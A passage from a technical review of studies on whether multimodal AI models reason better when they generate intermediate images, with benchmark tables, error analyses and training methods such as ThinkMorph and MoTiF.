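The percentages are rough. If 7 of 10 labelled failures on a benchmark have a bad instruction, the true share could be between about 35% and 93%. Drawing also didn't necessarily cause every failure. The larger Qwen3-VL got 77% of the VisualPuzzles questions wrong without drawing, so many of its failures there would probably have occurred anyway. A bad instruction in such a case shows that the model didn't know what to look for, which may also be why it couldn't answer the question directly.

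A further experiment with the larger Qwen3-VL replaced the steps to test them. In one condition, the researchers wrote a fixed instruction for the task and Nano-Banana drew the image. In another, they skipped the generator and supplied a correct intermediate image, called a *reference image*.

| Condition | Jigsaw | Spatial | Maze | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediate image | 47.3% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 65.4% |
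| The model's own instruction, generated image | 46.2% | 37.8% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| The researchers' instruction, generated image | 48.0% | 44.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Reference image | 49.8% | not tested | 49.8% | 67.5% |

On the spatial task, changing only who wrote the instruction raised accuracy from 37.8% to 44.3%, which supports the view that bad instructions lower accuracy. Reference images improved accuracy on all three tasks where Yu and colleagues tried them, but only by 2 to 5 points over no image. Even with a correct picture, the model failed half of the mazes. Removing both the bad instructions and the generation errors would therefore leave many wrong answers, because the model still has to use the picture correctly. They give no confidence intervals for these results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

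Generating an image lowered accuracy most on hard problems. With short, fixed instructions, accuracy was almost unchanged on easy jigsaws (76.8% without an image, 77.1% with one) and easy geometry problems (55.2% and 54.9%). On the hard versions, the image lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for jigsaws and 3.3 for geometry. A picture could help most on these problems, but the generator must also draw more complicated structures correctly.

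### Optional images, written reasoning and repeated edits

When Yu and colleagues let the two Qwen3-VL models choose whether to generate an image, the models did so on only 2% to 12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the text-only baseline. Forcing them to generate an image for every question lowered their accuracy by up to 12 points on VSTAR.

The models avoided most of the harm by hardly ever drawing, which doesn't establish that they can predict when a drawing will help. If drawing on every question lowers accuracy by 12 points, drawing on a random 2% to 12% of questions would lower it by only about 0.2 to 1.4 points.

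The generated images did not help when the model reasoned at length in text either. On ChartQAPro, written reasoning raised the larger Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 40.8% to 56.6%, but adding an image from FLUX.1-Kontext lowered it to 51.2%. Without written reasoning, the image lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. Written reasoning also increased the loss from adding an image on ERQA, from 1.5 to 7.9 points, but reduced it on MathVista, from 3.9 to 2.9.

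Yu and colleagues then tested whether further edits could repair a poor first image. The model wrote one instruction, and FLUX.1-Kontext applied it up to ten times, each time editing its own previous picture. At each point they tested, the model answered the question again using only the originals and the latest image.

| Edits | ChartQAPro | ERQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.16% | 42.50% | 67.70% |
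| 1 | 37.61% | 42.50% | 65.90% |
| 2 | 37.89% | 44.00% | 66.60% |
| 5 | 38.39% | 42.75% | 66.40% |
| 10 | 37.40% | 45.50% | 66.30% |

Accuracy on ChartQAPro and MathVista stayed below baseline throughout. ERQA finished 3 points above its baseline, a difference of 12 answers out of 400. After five edits the gain was one answer, so the final figure looks more like fluctuation than steady improvement. Each edit took 47 to 49 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, or about eight minutes for ten edits.

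Such small differences are unstable. In an earlier comparison with one and two images, the second image lowered accuracy further on all three benchmarks, but in the longer run, the second edit slightly raised it on all three.

### Separating joint training from drawing

A unified model can differ from an ordinary vision-language model even when it doesn't draw anything, because learning to generate images also changes the network that answers questions. In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this change separately from the effect of drawing. Their benchmark has 3,000 questions in 30 subtasks, covering subjects such as charts, geometry, physics, puzzles, spatial reasoning and perception. They tested more than 30 models and paired each unified model with a *base model*, the vision-language model it was built from or the closest available substitute.

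They define two differences:

joint-training effect = unified model's accuracy without drawing − base model's accuracy

drawing effect = unified model's accuracy with drawing − its accuracy without drawing

The total change from the base model to the unified model with drawing is the sum of two effects, one of which is the effect of drawing. The paper's main results table compares every score with the base model, so finding the drawing effect requires subtraction. The table has all the necessary scores for seven models.

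| Unified model | Base model | Without drawing | With drawing | Joint-training effect | Drawing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.35% | 35.84% | 36.10% | +2.49 | +0.26 |
| OmniGen2 | 34.45% | 31.99% | 31.87% | −2.46 | −0.12 |
| MIO | 23.73% | 20.70% | 19.00% | −3.03 | −1.70 |
| OneCAT-3B | 34.45% | 31.15% | 28.80% | −3.30 | −2.35 |
| ILLUME+ | 33.35% | 29.54% | 27.13% | −3.81 | −2.41 |
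| Show-o2 | 33.35% | 31.59% | 26.59% | −1.76 | −5.00 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.39% | 32.15% | 24.19% | −0.24 | −7.96 |

Six of the seven models were less accurate than their base model after joint training, and drawing an image lowered the accuracy of the same six further. Ovis-U1 lost almost nothing from joint training but nearly 8 points from drawing, while OmniGen2 lost much more from joint training than from drawing. Comparing only the base model with a unified model that draws would not separate these two losses.

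The joint-training effect is the less reliable of the two. BAGEL was built on a language model that couldn't read images, so Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, a separate vision-language model. BAGEL's gain of 2.49 points may partly reflect different training data. In four other unified models, the base model's network stayed unchanged during training, so they should have matched its scores exactly when they didn't draw. They scored 0.5 to 1.7 points lower, which Wen and colleagues attribute to details such as software versions and image processing. A measured effect of a point or two could therefore come entirely from such details.

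The results table also seems to have a copying error, since JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical scores in every category. This doesn't affect the seven models above.

The drawing effect is the difference between the same model's scores with and without drawing, so an imperfect base model can't distort it. Eleven unified models trained to edit images, including the four with unchanged networks, have both scores. Drawing lowered accuracy for eight of them and raised it by less than half a point for the other three. Models that had never learned to edit images did worse. X-Omni's accuracy, for example, fell from 30.86% to 19.87%.

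Wen and colleagues also tested pairs of separate systems. GPT-4o scored 38.96% alone and 35.44% with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image. The highest score in the study, 60.80%, came from Gemini Pro with Nano Banana Pro. There is no matching score for Gemini Pro alone, so that result doesn't show whether the pictures helped.

### Subtasks that improved

Some gains were much larger than the averages. In the maze and sliding-puzzle subtasks, the model draws the board after every move, so each image records the current state. With drawing, BAGEL's score rose from 2.15% to 28.10% on mazes and from 0.90% to 19.45% on sliding puzzles. Its scores without drawing were unusually low, but with drawing it also beat its base model, which scored 7.46% and 9.25%. These gains account for most of BAGEL's improvement in the puzzle category. Without that category, drawing would have lowered BAGEL's overall score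 by about 1.4 points.

The same procedure did not reliably help other models. Show-o2 improved by about 4 points on both puzzles, but Ovis-U1's accuracy fell from 33.39% to 0.74% on sliding puzzles and from 13.44% to 0.25% on mazes. Using drawings to keep track of a puzzle appears to work only if the model can draw each new board accurately enough.

More models improved on multi-step spatial reasoning, where six of the seven in the table scored higher with drawing. Ovis-U1 rose from 12% to 27%, three others gained at least 7 points, and two gained 3 or less. BAGEL fell by 1 point. The subtask seems to have only 100 questions, so the smaller changes are weak evidence, but nearly all the changes were in the same direction.

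### Scoring the intermediate image

Wen and colleagues also scored the intermediate images to find out why drawing helped or hurt. GPT-4o acted as the judge and gave each example two scores from 1 to 5:

- *Reasoning-to-visual alignment* (RA) measures whether the image carries out the drawing instruction. Following the instruction counts for 40%, visual quality for 30% and relevance to the question for 30%.
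- *Answer-to-visual alignment* (AL) measures whether the answer fits the image and the question. Consistency with the image counts for 50%, addressing the question for 30% and coherent reasoning for 20%.

Neither score measures accuracy. A model that draws a white stool and then answers "white" would do well on the largest part of AL, even if the stool in the photograph is blue.

GPT-4o with GPT-image had the highest average RA, 3.73, and an AL of 4.09, yet drawing lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points. One of those two models was also the judge, which may have raised the pair's scores. BAGEL had an RA of 2.86 and an AL of 3.61, and Ovis-U1 had 2.01 and 3.14. Across the seven unified models in the table, the rank correlation between RA and the change in accuracy from drawing is 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

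Wen and colleagues conclude that good alignment is necessary but not sufficient for drawing to help. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. Perception tasks had some of the highest alignment scores, but drawing rarely improved their accuracy, probably because the model could already see what it needed in the original image.

The claim that alignment is necessary is harder to accept, because Show-o2's accuracy on mazes and sliding puzzles went up even though its puzzle drawings had an average RA of 1.06, almost the lowest possible score. Working through the puzzle one move at a time may have helped even though the pictures were useless. A control could test this by giving the model the same sequence of steps with uninformative images, similar to the repeated original in the study by Yu and colleagues.

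### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that an intermediate image usually lowers accuracy, including on tasks that depend on exact details. In the study by Yu and colleagues, all 13 pipelines lost accuracy on charts. In UniG2U-Bench, all seven models in the table above also lost accuracy on charts, by between 1 point (BAGEL) and 58 points (Ovis-U1). Drawing was more useful when the question involved a scene or a state that the original picture didn't show, such as a chair in a new place or a puzzle after several moves.

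The studies differ in who writes the drawing instruction. Yu and colleagues let the model write its own, and most of the failures they labelled began with that instruction. Wen and colleagues wrote a prompt for each subtask in advance, such as a request for a diagram of the forces in a mechanics problem. The unified models still tended to lose accuracy, so poor instructions can't be the only cause. However, a model can make many mistakes even when the prompt is written in advance. If the prompt tells it to highlight the parts of a chart that matter for the question, for example, the model still has to work out which parts those are.

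Both studies tested BAGEL. Drawing lowered its average score by 1.7 points on the ten tasks that Yu and colleagues used, despite large gains on two of them, and raised it by 0.26 points on UniG2U-Bench because of the puzzles. The average effect of drawing therefore depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes. UniG2U-Bench deliberately favours tasks where a picture might help, which makes its generally negative results more striking.

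Neither study settles what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Yu and colleagues used the original Nano-Banana, which has since had several successors, and most of the unified models in UniG2U-Bench date from 2025. Both studies also mainly tested models that had not been trained to draw as part of their reasoning. Some models with that training do gain accuracy from their own pictures.

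## Tasks on which generated images help

Suppose someone folds a sheet of paper four times, punches holes in it and asks how many holes the open sheet will have. A model that solves this in words has to record the paper's outline and the position of every hole, then update the record at each unfolding. One slip can make the final count wrong. A drawing of the partly opened sheet shows the outline and the holes directly. Drawings have the same advantage when a task involves viewing an object from a new angle or adding a line to a geometry figure, since one line can create several new triangles that take a paragraph to describe.

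Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, hypothesize that for problems grounded in the physical world, generated images carry more information than written descriptions and draw on more useful prior knowledge. They are less sure about mathematics, because symbols already describe most mathematical problems almost completely and language models have been trained extensively on them.

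Drawing should help a model when the state of the problem is hard to write down, and make little difference when two coordinates are enough to describe it. We can test this by training one model to solve the same problems with and without drawing.

### The formal argument

Wu and colleagues describe a chain of thought as alternating between reasoning steps, r, and representations of the current state, o, which can be text or images. They prove that

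error in the answer ≤ total error in the r steps + total error in the o steps

Each error is measured as a KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match those of an ideal reasoner and grows as they differ more. Drawing the state adds to the total error for the o steps, but it can still help if the pictures make the reasoning steps easier to learn.

Another result limits how much a picture can reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step:

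I(o ; r | input and earlier r) ≤ min[ I(o ; s), I(r ; s and earlier r) ]

Here s is the true state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. How much a picture can help is limited both by how much it reveals about the state and by how much the next step depends on the state. For example, a detailed background in a drawing of a maze adds details the generator could get wrong but doesn't help anyone choose a route.

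In theory, generated images have no benefit if the input fully determines the starting state and every move has only one possible outcome, because an ideal reasoner could work out every later state without a picture. Wu and colleagues use this theorem to explain why drawing didn't help their model with mazes. But the same conditions seem to hold for folded paper and for a ball bouncing off walls, where drawing did help. The theorem assumes unlimited data and capacity, so the gains on those tasks must come from the limits of a real network.

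Wu and colleagues' argument about prior knowledge fits these results better. A model should need less fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) when the task resembles what it has already learned. The web has plenty of pictures and videos of people folding paper, but few detailed written accounts of where each layer goes. They prove a general bound in which the error can grow with the distance between the earlier training data and the new task, but they don't measure that distance for pictures or text.

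### Folded paper, stacked cubes and real rooms

To test the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on seven tasks, with 2,000 to 10,661 training examples per task. They trained one version to draw the state after each step and another to write the state in symbols, such as a grid of characters showing where the holes were. They trained a third to reason in text without writing out the full state.

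Drawing was clearly the most accurate approach on four synthetic tasks: unfolding paper, predicting which hole a bouncing ball would enter, following instructions to add or change objects in a scene, and working out how a stack of cubes looks from an unseen side. On paper folding, the drawing version matched the symbol-writing version with less than a quarter of the training examples.

With cubes, drawing remained better at every stack size, with a gain of about 10% on stacks larger than any in the training data. More than half of the drawn views had the right shape. The written views were almost never right on the larger stacks, even though about half the questions required only the mirror image of a view the model had already received. However, the drawings were checked less strictly. A program compared the written views with the correct ones character by character, while Gemini 3 Pro judged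 the drawings and could have overlooked a misplaced cube.

The results on photographs of real rooms were mixed. Across six kinds of questions about position, average accuracy rose from 34.8% without drawing to 38.4% with it. The whole gain came from two kinds, about where an object or an area is relative to the camera. Accuracy on these rose from 46.5% to 60.9% and from 37.3% to 54.4%, while accuracy on the other four fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points. In one successful example, the model had to locate a potted plant relative to the viewer. It drew the view after a turn to the left, didn't find the right part of the room, then drew the view to the right and recognised the window and chair beside the plant. Drawing a turned view nearly answers a question like this, but helps much less with where two distant objects are relative to each other.

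### Grids that text can describe

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, tested image generation on simpler scenes. In their method, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, the model redraws the scene after every move. They fine-tuned Anole-7B, a unified model built on Chameleon, on three games played on small grids: walking through a maze, carrying a printer to a table, and crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. In each game, the model received a map and a list of moves and had to predict the outcome.

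| What the model produced | Maze | Printer | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Text with a description of the map and coordinates | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Text with coordinates but no description of the map | 70.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Text and a picture after each move | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Reasoning in text with a written description of the map beat drawing on two of the three games. On the third, the frozen lake, it scored 24 points lower than drawing and lower even than answering directly. The lake has more objects to transcribe, and 91% of the text version's mistakes came from misreading the coordinates of the holes, before the model had traced any moves. Text accuracy dropped from 94% on a 3 × 3 lake to 39% on a 6 × 6 one, while drawing stayed above 83%. A model that redraws the lake can copy the holes from the previous picture without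 listing them.

This works only if the pictures are accurate. Anole draws by predicting image tokens, and normal training treats every wrong token as equally wrong, even if one is a slightly different shade and another puts the player in the wrong square. Li and colleagues added a penalty based on how different each token looks from the correct one:

penalty = Σ over positions Σ over tokens k of P(k) · distance(k, correct token)

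where P(k) is the probability the model gives to token k. Without the penalty, the share of maze moves drawn correctly dropped from 93% to 64%, and accuracy on the maze questions dropped from 93.0% to 74.7%. Since the two versions differed only in how they learned to draw, this is good evidence that the quality of the pictures affected the answers.

Li and colleagues also gave Anole's pictures to GPT-4o, which had not been trained on these games. Its accuracy on the frozen lake rose from 46.6% with written reasoning to 80.2% with the pictures. Much of this gain probably came from Anole's training, because the last picture already shows where Anole placed the player.

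Wu and colleagues found no notable benefit from drawing on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. On mazes, the version that neither drew its position nor wrote its coordinates was the most accurate, by a small margin. They trained a small network to predict the missing coordinates from BAGEL's internal activations. After BAGEL was fine-tuned, these predictions were nearly perfect on 5 × 5 mazes, so the model was tracking its position without stating it. The lack of such training may explain why drawing helped BAGEL on mazes in UniG2U-Bench, where it solved only about 2% without pictures.

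### Training on a mixture of tasks

Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkMorph*, fine-tuned BAGEL on about 25,000 examples from four tasks. The intermediate images showed a jigsaw with its pieces rearranged, a safe route drawn across a grid, a red box around a small object in a photograph, or a chart with parts highlighted. They also trained versions that used only text or only images, which provide a more direct comparison than the base model.

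| Test | BAGEL before training | Text only | Images only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 0.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Jigsaws like those in training | 35.0% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| A different jigsaw test | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| VSTAR (small objects) | 55.5% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| Charts | 62.1% | 81.7% | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| MMVP (visual details) | 70.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 82.7% |

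On VSTAR, the version trained with both text and images answered about 15 more of the 191 questions correctly than the text-only version. By contrast, all 13 pipelines that Yu and colleagues tested lost accuracy on that benchmark. One likely reason for the gain is that the version's training examples marked the object with a box. The box showed which part of the original photograph to examine, and the rest of the photograph could stay unchanged.

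Text alone was slightly better on charts. Once the model had written down the relevant bars and their values, it did not need the bars highlighted to do the calculation.

A single model trained on all four tasks scored 20.7 points higher than BAGEL on average over nine benchmarks. Most of that gain came from navigation and jigsaws, where scores rose by 75 and 44 points. On the six benchmarks that Gu and colleagues count as outside the training tasks, scores rose by 8.6 points on average. That is still a useful gain, but BAGEL did not have the extra training, so the gain combines the effect of drawing with the effect of that training.

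Designing intermediate images by hand for every new task takes a lot of work. *ThinkMorph-SSL*, the successor to ThinkMorph, reduces that work by adding an earlier stage of training on 270,896 ordinary pictures. A program damages each picture, for example by shuffling its pieces, removing its colour or adding noise. Without any question or instruction, the model describes the damaged picture, draws a repaired one and describes the result. It then trains on 180,490 questions with useful intermediate images, such as a panorama that joins two photographs of a room.

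The extra stage raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points over three benchmarks, compared with the same question training alone. More training of any kind might have helped, but the order also mattered. On MindCube, a test of reasoning across several views, a model that first trained on the damaged pictures reached 66.6%, while one that trained on both datasets mixed together stayed near 57%.

The model trained with the full method scored 11.3 points higher than BAGEL on average over twelve benchmarks. In that comparison, BAGEL reasoned in text for up to 4,000 tokens, and on the hardest spatial tests many of its replies ended without an answer and counted as wrong. When BAGEL answered directly, it scored higher than the trained model on four of the twelve benchmarks. The average gain falls to about 4.3 points when the trained model is compared with the best of BAGEL's three text settings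 on each benchmark. Half of that gain comes from MindCube, which resembles some of the training tasks.

### Correct images and the model's own images

A correct image doesn't necessarily help a model that hasn't learned to use one. *ThinkMorph-SSL* tested BAGEL on 500 spatial questions before training it. The model scored 47.4% with text reasoning and 41.2% when it had to generate an image. Replacing the generated image with a reference image raised the score only to 42.0%.

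After training, attempts at the same question were more accurate with a drawing than without one (31.3% versus 18.5% on a test of real scenes). Attempts were also wrong more often when the drawing had a serious defect (67.8%) than when it didn't (47.4%). Both results are consistent with the model using its pictures, but they don't prove it, because the model chose when to draw and an attempt without a picture departs from the format it learned in training. A more direct test is to remove the images, which researchers have done with the original ThinkMorph.

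Stronger models can get more from reference images. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems for which people prepared 936 correct intermediate images. The models received either the problem alone or the problem with its reference images and a prompt to reason from them, and they drew no images themselves. The table shows the average accuracy of 15 commercial models.

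| Problems | Problem alone | With reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| Physics | 20.6% | 40.0% |
| Spatial and logical puzzles | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Cause and effect | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| All | 13.3% | 18.0% |

With correct reference images, accuracy nearly doubled in physics but hardly changed on puzzles. GPT-5, the best model overall with these images, rose from 16.5% to 25.9%. The images sometimes reduced accuracy, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 17.2% to 10.1% on cause-and-effect problems.

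Zhou and colleagues conclude that text can't fully replace the reference images, because detailed written guidance for each type of problem raised the commercial models' accuracy by only 1.4 points over a general prompt. But this guidance explained how to approach a type of problem, whereas a reference image also supplied part of the solution to the specific problem. In one example, the model had to outline two sets of points and count the red dots in the overlap. The reference image showed both outlines, so the model only had to count the dots. A fairer comparison would give the model the same partial solution in words.

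MIRA measures how much a model gains from being given a correct partial solution as a picture. A model that draws its own picture would have to find that partial solution and draw it accurately, so it would probably gain less.

A model might get closer to a correct picture by checking its own work. Chern and colleagues trained Anole to do this in two ways. The model either draws the objects in a complicated prompt separately and then combines them, or draws a complete picture, criticizes it and draws an improved version. The best result on prompts with several objects rose from 38% to 57%. These scores measure the final image, and the model had no question to answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that criticism and redrawing improve reasoning. Chern and colleagues chose image generation over a task such as a maze because text can describe every step of a maze.

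### How fair the comparisons with text are

Most of the large gains come from narrow tasks the model had trained on. A program generated six of Wu and colleagues' seven tasks, and Li and colleagues' three games all have small grids and fixed rules. The test problems usually came from the same program as the training problems. Results on the larger cube stacks and on the outside benchmarks for the two ThinkMorph models are better evidence that the skill transfers, but those gains are smaller.

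The result also depends on how good the text version is. In Li and colleagues' maze test, accuracy dropped from 97.9% to 70.2% when the text left out the description of the map. Gu and colleagues used GPT-4.1's solutions to each problem as their text demonstrations. The related model GPT-4o scored only 33.5% on the navigation test, so poor demonstrations may explain part of the 37-point gap between the text-only version and the version with text and images. For the bouncing ball and the changing scene, Wu and colleagues didn't train a version that wrote out the full state, because models struggle to give exact coordinates. They therefore compared drawing only with text that left the positions vague.

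Two of the researchers' controls strengthen the case for drawing. Training in image generation might have weakened BAGEL's reasoning in text, so they trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model built on the same language model, on the same written chains of reasoning. It did about as well as BAGEL reasoning in text and worse than BAGEL reasoning with drawings. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy both with text and with drawing, but the gap remained.

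None of these comparisons gave text and drawing equal computing time. Anole uses 1,024 tokens for each picture, so a typical maze with nine moves requires more than 9,000 image tokens, far more than a list of coordinates. However, longer text might not match the accuracy of drawing. When *ThinkMorph-SSL* raised BAGEL's limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of written reasoning, its average on the hardest spatial tests rose by only 1.4 points. Drawing can also be made faster. The paper's trained model took about 62 seconds per VSTAR question, compared with 44 for BAGEL's written reasoning, but reusing computation between denoising steps cut the trained model's time to 21 seconds without lowering accuracy.

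### When drawing is worth it

Generated images have most clearly helped models trained to draw a specific kind of picture and reason from it, on tasks where the picture shows a state that is hard to describe in words. The generator also has to draw that state accurately, as the frozen lake results show. Models without such training have sometimes improved too, for example when judging whether an object would fit in a new place, but mostly when they did poorly without a picture. Text has worked as well or better when a few coordinates or chart values contain all the information required for the next step.

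A system that could choose between text and drawing might do better than either alone. On the frozen lake, at least one of Li and colleagues' text and drawing versions was right on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.6% for drawing alone. To reach 92.5%, a system would have to pick the correct version every time only one was right. Early results suggest that a model can learn part of this choice. A version of ThinkMorph trained only on reasoning chains that included pictures skipped the picture on 5.3% of questions in one test. It answered 81% of those correctly, compared with 74% when Gu and colleagues had it answer the same questions with a picture.

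## Errors in drawing from text and in reading the drawing

A generated image can help only if it shows what the model meant to draw and the model then reads it correctly. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the notation for a chain of text and images, measured failures at each step separately. They also trained a model to reduce both kinds of failure with a method called MoTiF.

### Measuring the two errors

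For each intermediate image, they compare the state that the instruction intended, the one drawn in the image and the one that the model read from it. A state contains whatever matters for the task, such as the player's position in a maze. If d is a distance between two states, and equals zero when they agree, then

generation error = d(intended, drawn)

reading error = d(drawn, read)

and the total for a chain is

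loss = Σ over images [ α · d(intended, drawn) + β · d(drawn, read) ]

where α and β are positive weights for the two kinds of error.

In the paper's maze example, the model first writes a plan of two steps left, four down, four up, and so on. It then makes a generation error by drawing a blue path that departs from these moves and passes through walls. When it reads its own drawing, it makes a reading error by writing that the path reaches the goal without hitting any walls, and then gives a confident wrong answer.

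The model's reading agrees with its plan rather than its drawing. Suppose the drawn path differs from the planned one in three squares, and the model repeats the plan when it describes the drawing. If d counts the differing squares and both weights are 1, the loss is 3 + 3 = 6. Someone who checked only the text would find no contradiction, because the text before the image agrees with the text after it. Snowballing may explain the misreading, since the plan is already in the context and a report of success is a likely continuation.

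The loss doesn't include planning errors. Going four steps down and then four steps up retraces the same squares, so this plan was probably poor, but a model that drew and read it faithfully would have a loss of zero.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute d. In the experiments, a vision-language model scores each step 1 or 0. A drawing passes only if all the relevant objects, positions and markings match those in a correct image, including any that should have stayed the same. A stretch of text passes only if it describes the previous image accurately, contains sound reasoning, gives a clear next instruction and follows the required format. The text score therefore covers more than the reading error in the formula, because the model being tested could read the image correctly and still fail for reasoning badly about it.

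### Correct text, wrong picture

In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied generation errors with prompts that require reasoning before drawing. In one prompt, three green apples lie on a table, and a person moves two of them into a white bowl and then moves one back. BAGEL correctly wrote that this leaves two apples on the table and one in the bowl, and its drawing instruction gave the same numbers, but its picture had three apples on the table.

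The benchmark has 2,000 prompts in five categories, and the table gives BAGEL's results on a subset of 500. For the third column, the model drew with the original prompt, its reasoning and its drawing instruction in context. For the last column, it had only the instruction.

| What the model has to work out | Text correct | Image correct, full context | Image correct, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
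| What a piece of code would display | 93% | 30% | 58% |
| How many objects remain | 94% | 14% | 51% |
| Where objects go | 88% | 15% | 58% |
| How objects look after a change | 96% | 19% | 60% |
| Which letters to write | 96% | 11% | 86% |
| All | 93.4% | 17.8% | 62.6% |

BAGEL's text was nearly always right, but fewer than one in five of its pictures were. That share more than tripled when it drew from the instruction alone, and all eight open models in the study improved under the same condition. ThinkMorph rose from 15.4% to 51.4%, even though its training had included drawing during reasoning.

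The rest of the text seems to mislead the generator. One prompt described a cup of iced coffee after the customer had finished the drink. BAGEL's instruction called for a cup empty except for the ice, but the picture contained brown liquid, which had appeared in the reasoning's description of the full cup. Length alone explains little of the effect. When Yang and colleagues repeated the instruction until it was about as long as the full reasoning, accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 60.4%.

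Hiding the earlier text from the generator would not remove all generation errors. Even with instructions that people had checked against the correct answer, BAGEL drew only 69.6% of the scenes correctly. The automated judge disagreed with people on about 8% of images in a check on another model, so its mistakes could explain some of these failures but probably not most. The separate generators in Yu and colleagues' pipelines received only the instruction and the input picture, and still lost important details. In a longer chain, a new drawing may also have to match earlier ones, which is impossible if the generator doesn't receive them.

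When Yang and colleagues sorted BAGEL's errors on UReason, only 5.8% came from wrong reasoning, while in 75.4% the model had worked out the right scene and then drawn it wrongly. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, traced 66% of their labelled failures to a bad drawing instruction. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A UReason prompt determines what the final scene must contain, so the model only has to work it out. In Yu and colleagues' pipelines, the model had to decide what kind of picture would help answer a question, and it often chose a useless one.

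### Reading a picture and reasoning from it

A model can also perceive an image correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested this by giving seven vision-language models the same problems as text and as pictures of that text. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one of the tests, GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren.

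| Model | All as text | All as an image | Instruction as text, problem as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| InternVL3.5 (8 billion) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Pixtral (12 billion) | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% |

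Qwen3-VL lost 63 points when the problem came as an image. Its replies averaged 617 characters for text and only 32 for images, so it was answering with almost no working. It could read the images well enough, since it scored 94.8% when Sun and colleagues had it transcribe each image first and then solve the problem from its own transcription.

They also found that a model could learn to reason at length about images. They collected Qwen3-VL's correct solutions to problems given as text, then trained it to write the same solutions when given the problems as images. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The training changed only the language part of the model, so the image encoder must already have been extracting the necessary information.

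Only two of the seven models did much worse on GSM8K when everything was given as an image. The larger Qwen2.5-VL lost a fraction of a point, and the other four did as well or better. On QASPER, a test with questions about scientific papers, all five models compared did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text. Black text on a white canvas is an unusual kind of picture, and the choice of font alone could change accuracy by up to 38 points.

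The last column of the table is the closest to the case of an intermediate image, which also comes with text. In this column, GPT-5.2 lost about 11 points, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL failed almost completely, although it had no trouble when the instruction was part of the image. Whether a model reasons about a picture can evidently depend on small details of how the picture is presented.

### Misperception in current models

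More reasoning helps much less when the model has misperceived the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single attempt. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

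About 58% of the questions included an image, so perception errors made up more of the failures than the mix of questions alone would suggest. A language model assigned a cause to one wrong reply for each combination of model and question. A second model agreed on 84% of the causes and put the share of perception errors at 72%.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned. They grouped the questions into sets of four similar versions and counted a set as passed only if the model was right on four attempts at every version. With less reasoning, the pass rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. When a model miscounts four mugs as five, reasoning for longer from the wrong count won't correct it.

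Most of the pictures in this test were AI-generated, which makes the test unusually relevant to intermediate images. Some of the pictures may therefore contain confusing defects, although people were more accurate on the visual questions than on any other kind. The test includes only questions that at least one model had failed, so the 73% describes failures on a difficult selection rather than on everyday pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak on a separate set of 2,876 perception questions that people find easy.

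The two kinds of reading error therefore need different remedies. Qwen3-VL had the information it needed from a picture of a word problem but had to be taught to use it. A model checking a path drawn through a maze has to see whether the line crosses a wall, but current models misjudge positions and paths more often than anything else.

### How MoTiF trains a model

Li and colleagues trained BAGEL on four kinds of puzzle, with a separate model for each:

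- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle
- finding a path through a maze
- changing, adding or removing objects in a scene and then answering a question about it
- predicting where a bouncing ball will end up

A program solved each puzzle and drew the correct intermediate images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a vision-language model from Google, then rewrote the solution as a chain of text and images.

Training on these correct chains teaches the model what to write and draw, but not how to respond to a wrong picture, because it never sees one. The first stage of MoTiF adds examples that contain wrong pictures. The researchers replace one image in a correct chain with a wrong one and have Gemini write the text that should follow. This text points out the error, then either continues from what the picture should have shown or repeats the drawing instruction so that the model draws again. A judge discards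 examples where the text doesn't deal with the error properly. The model is then trained to produce the corrected text and the correct images, but not the wrong images.

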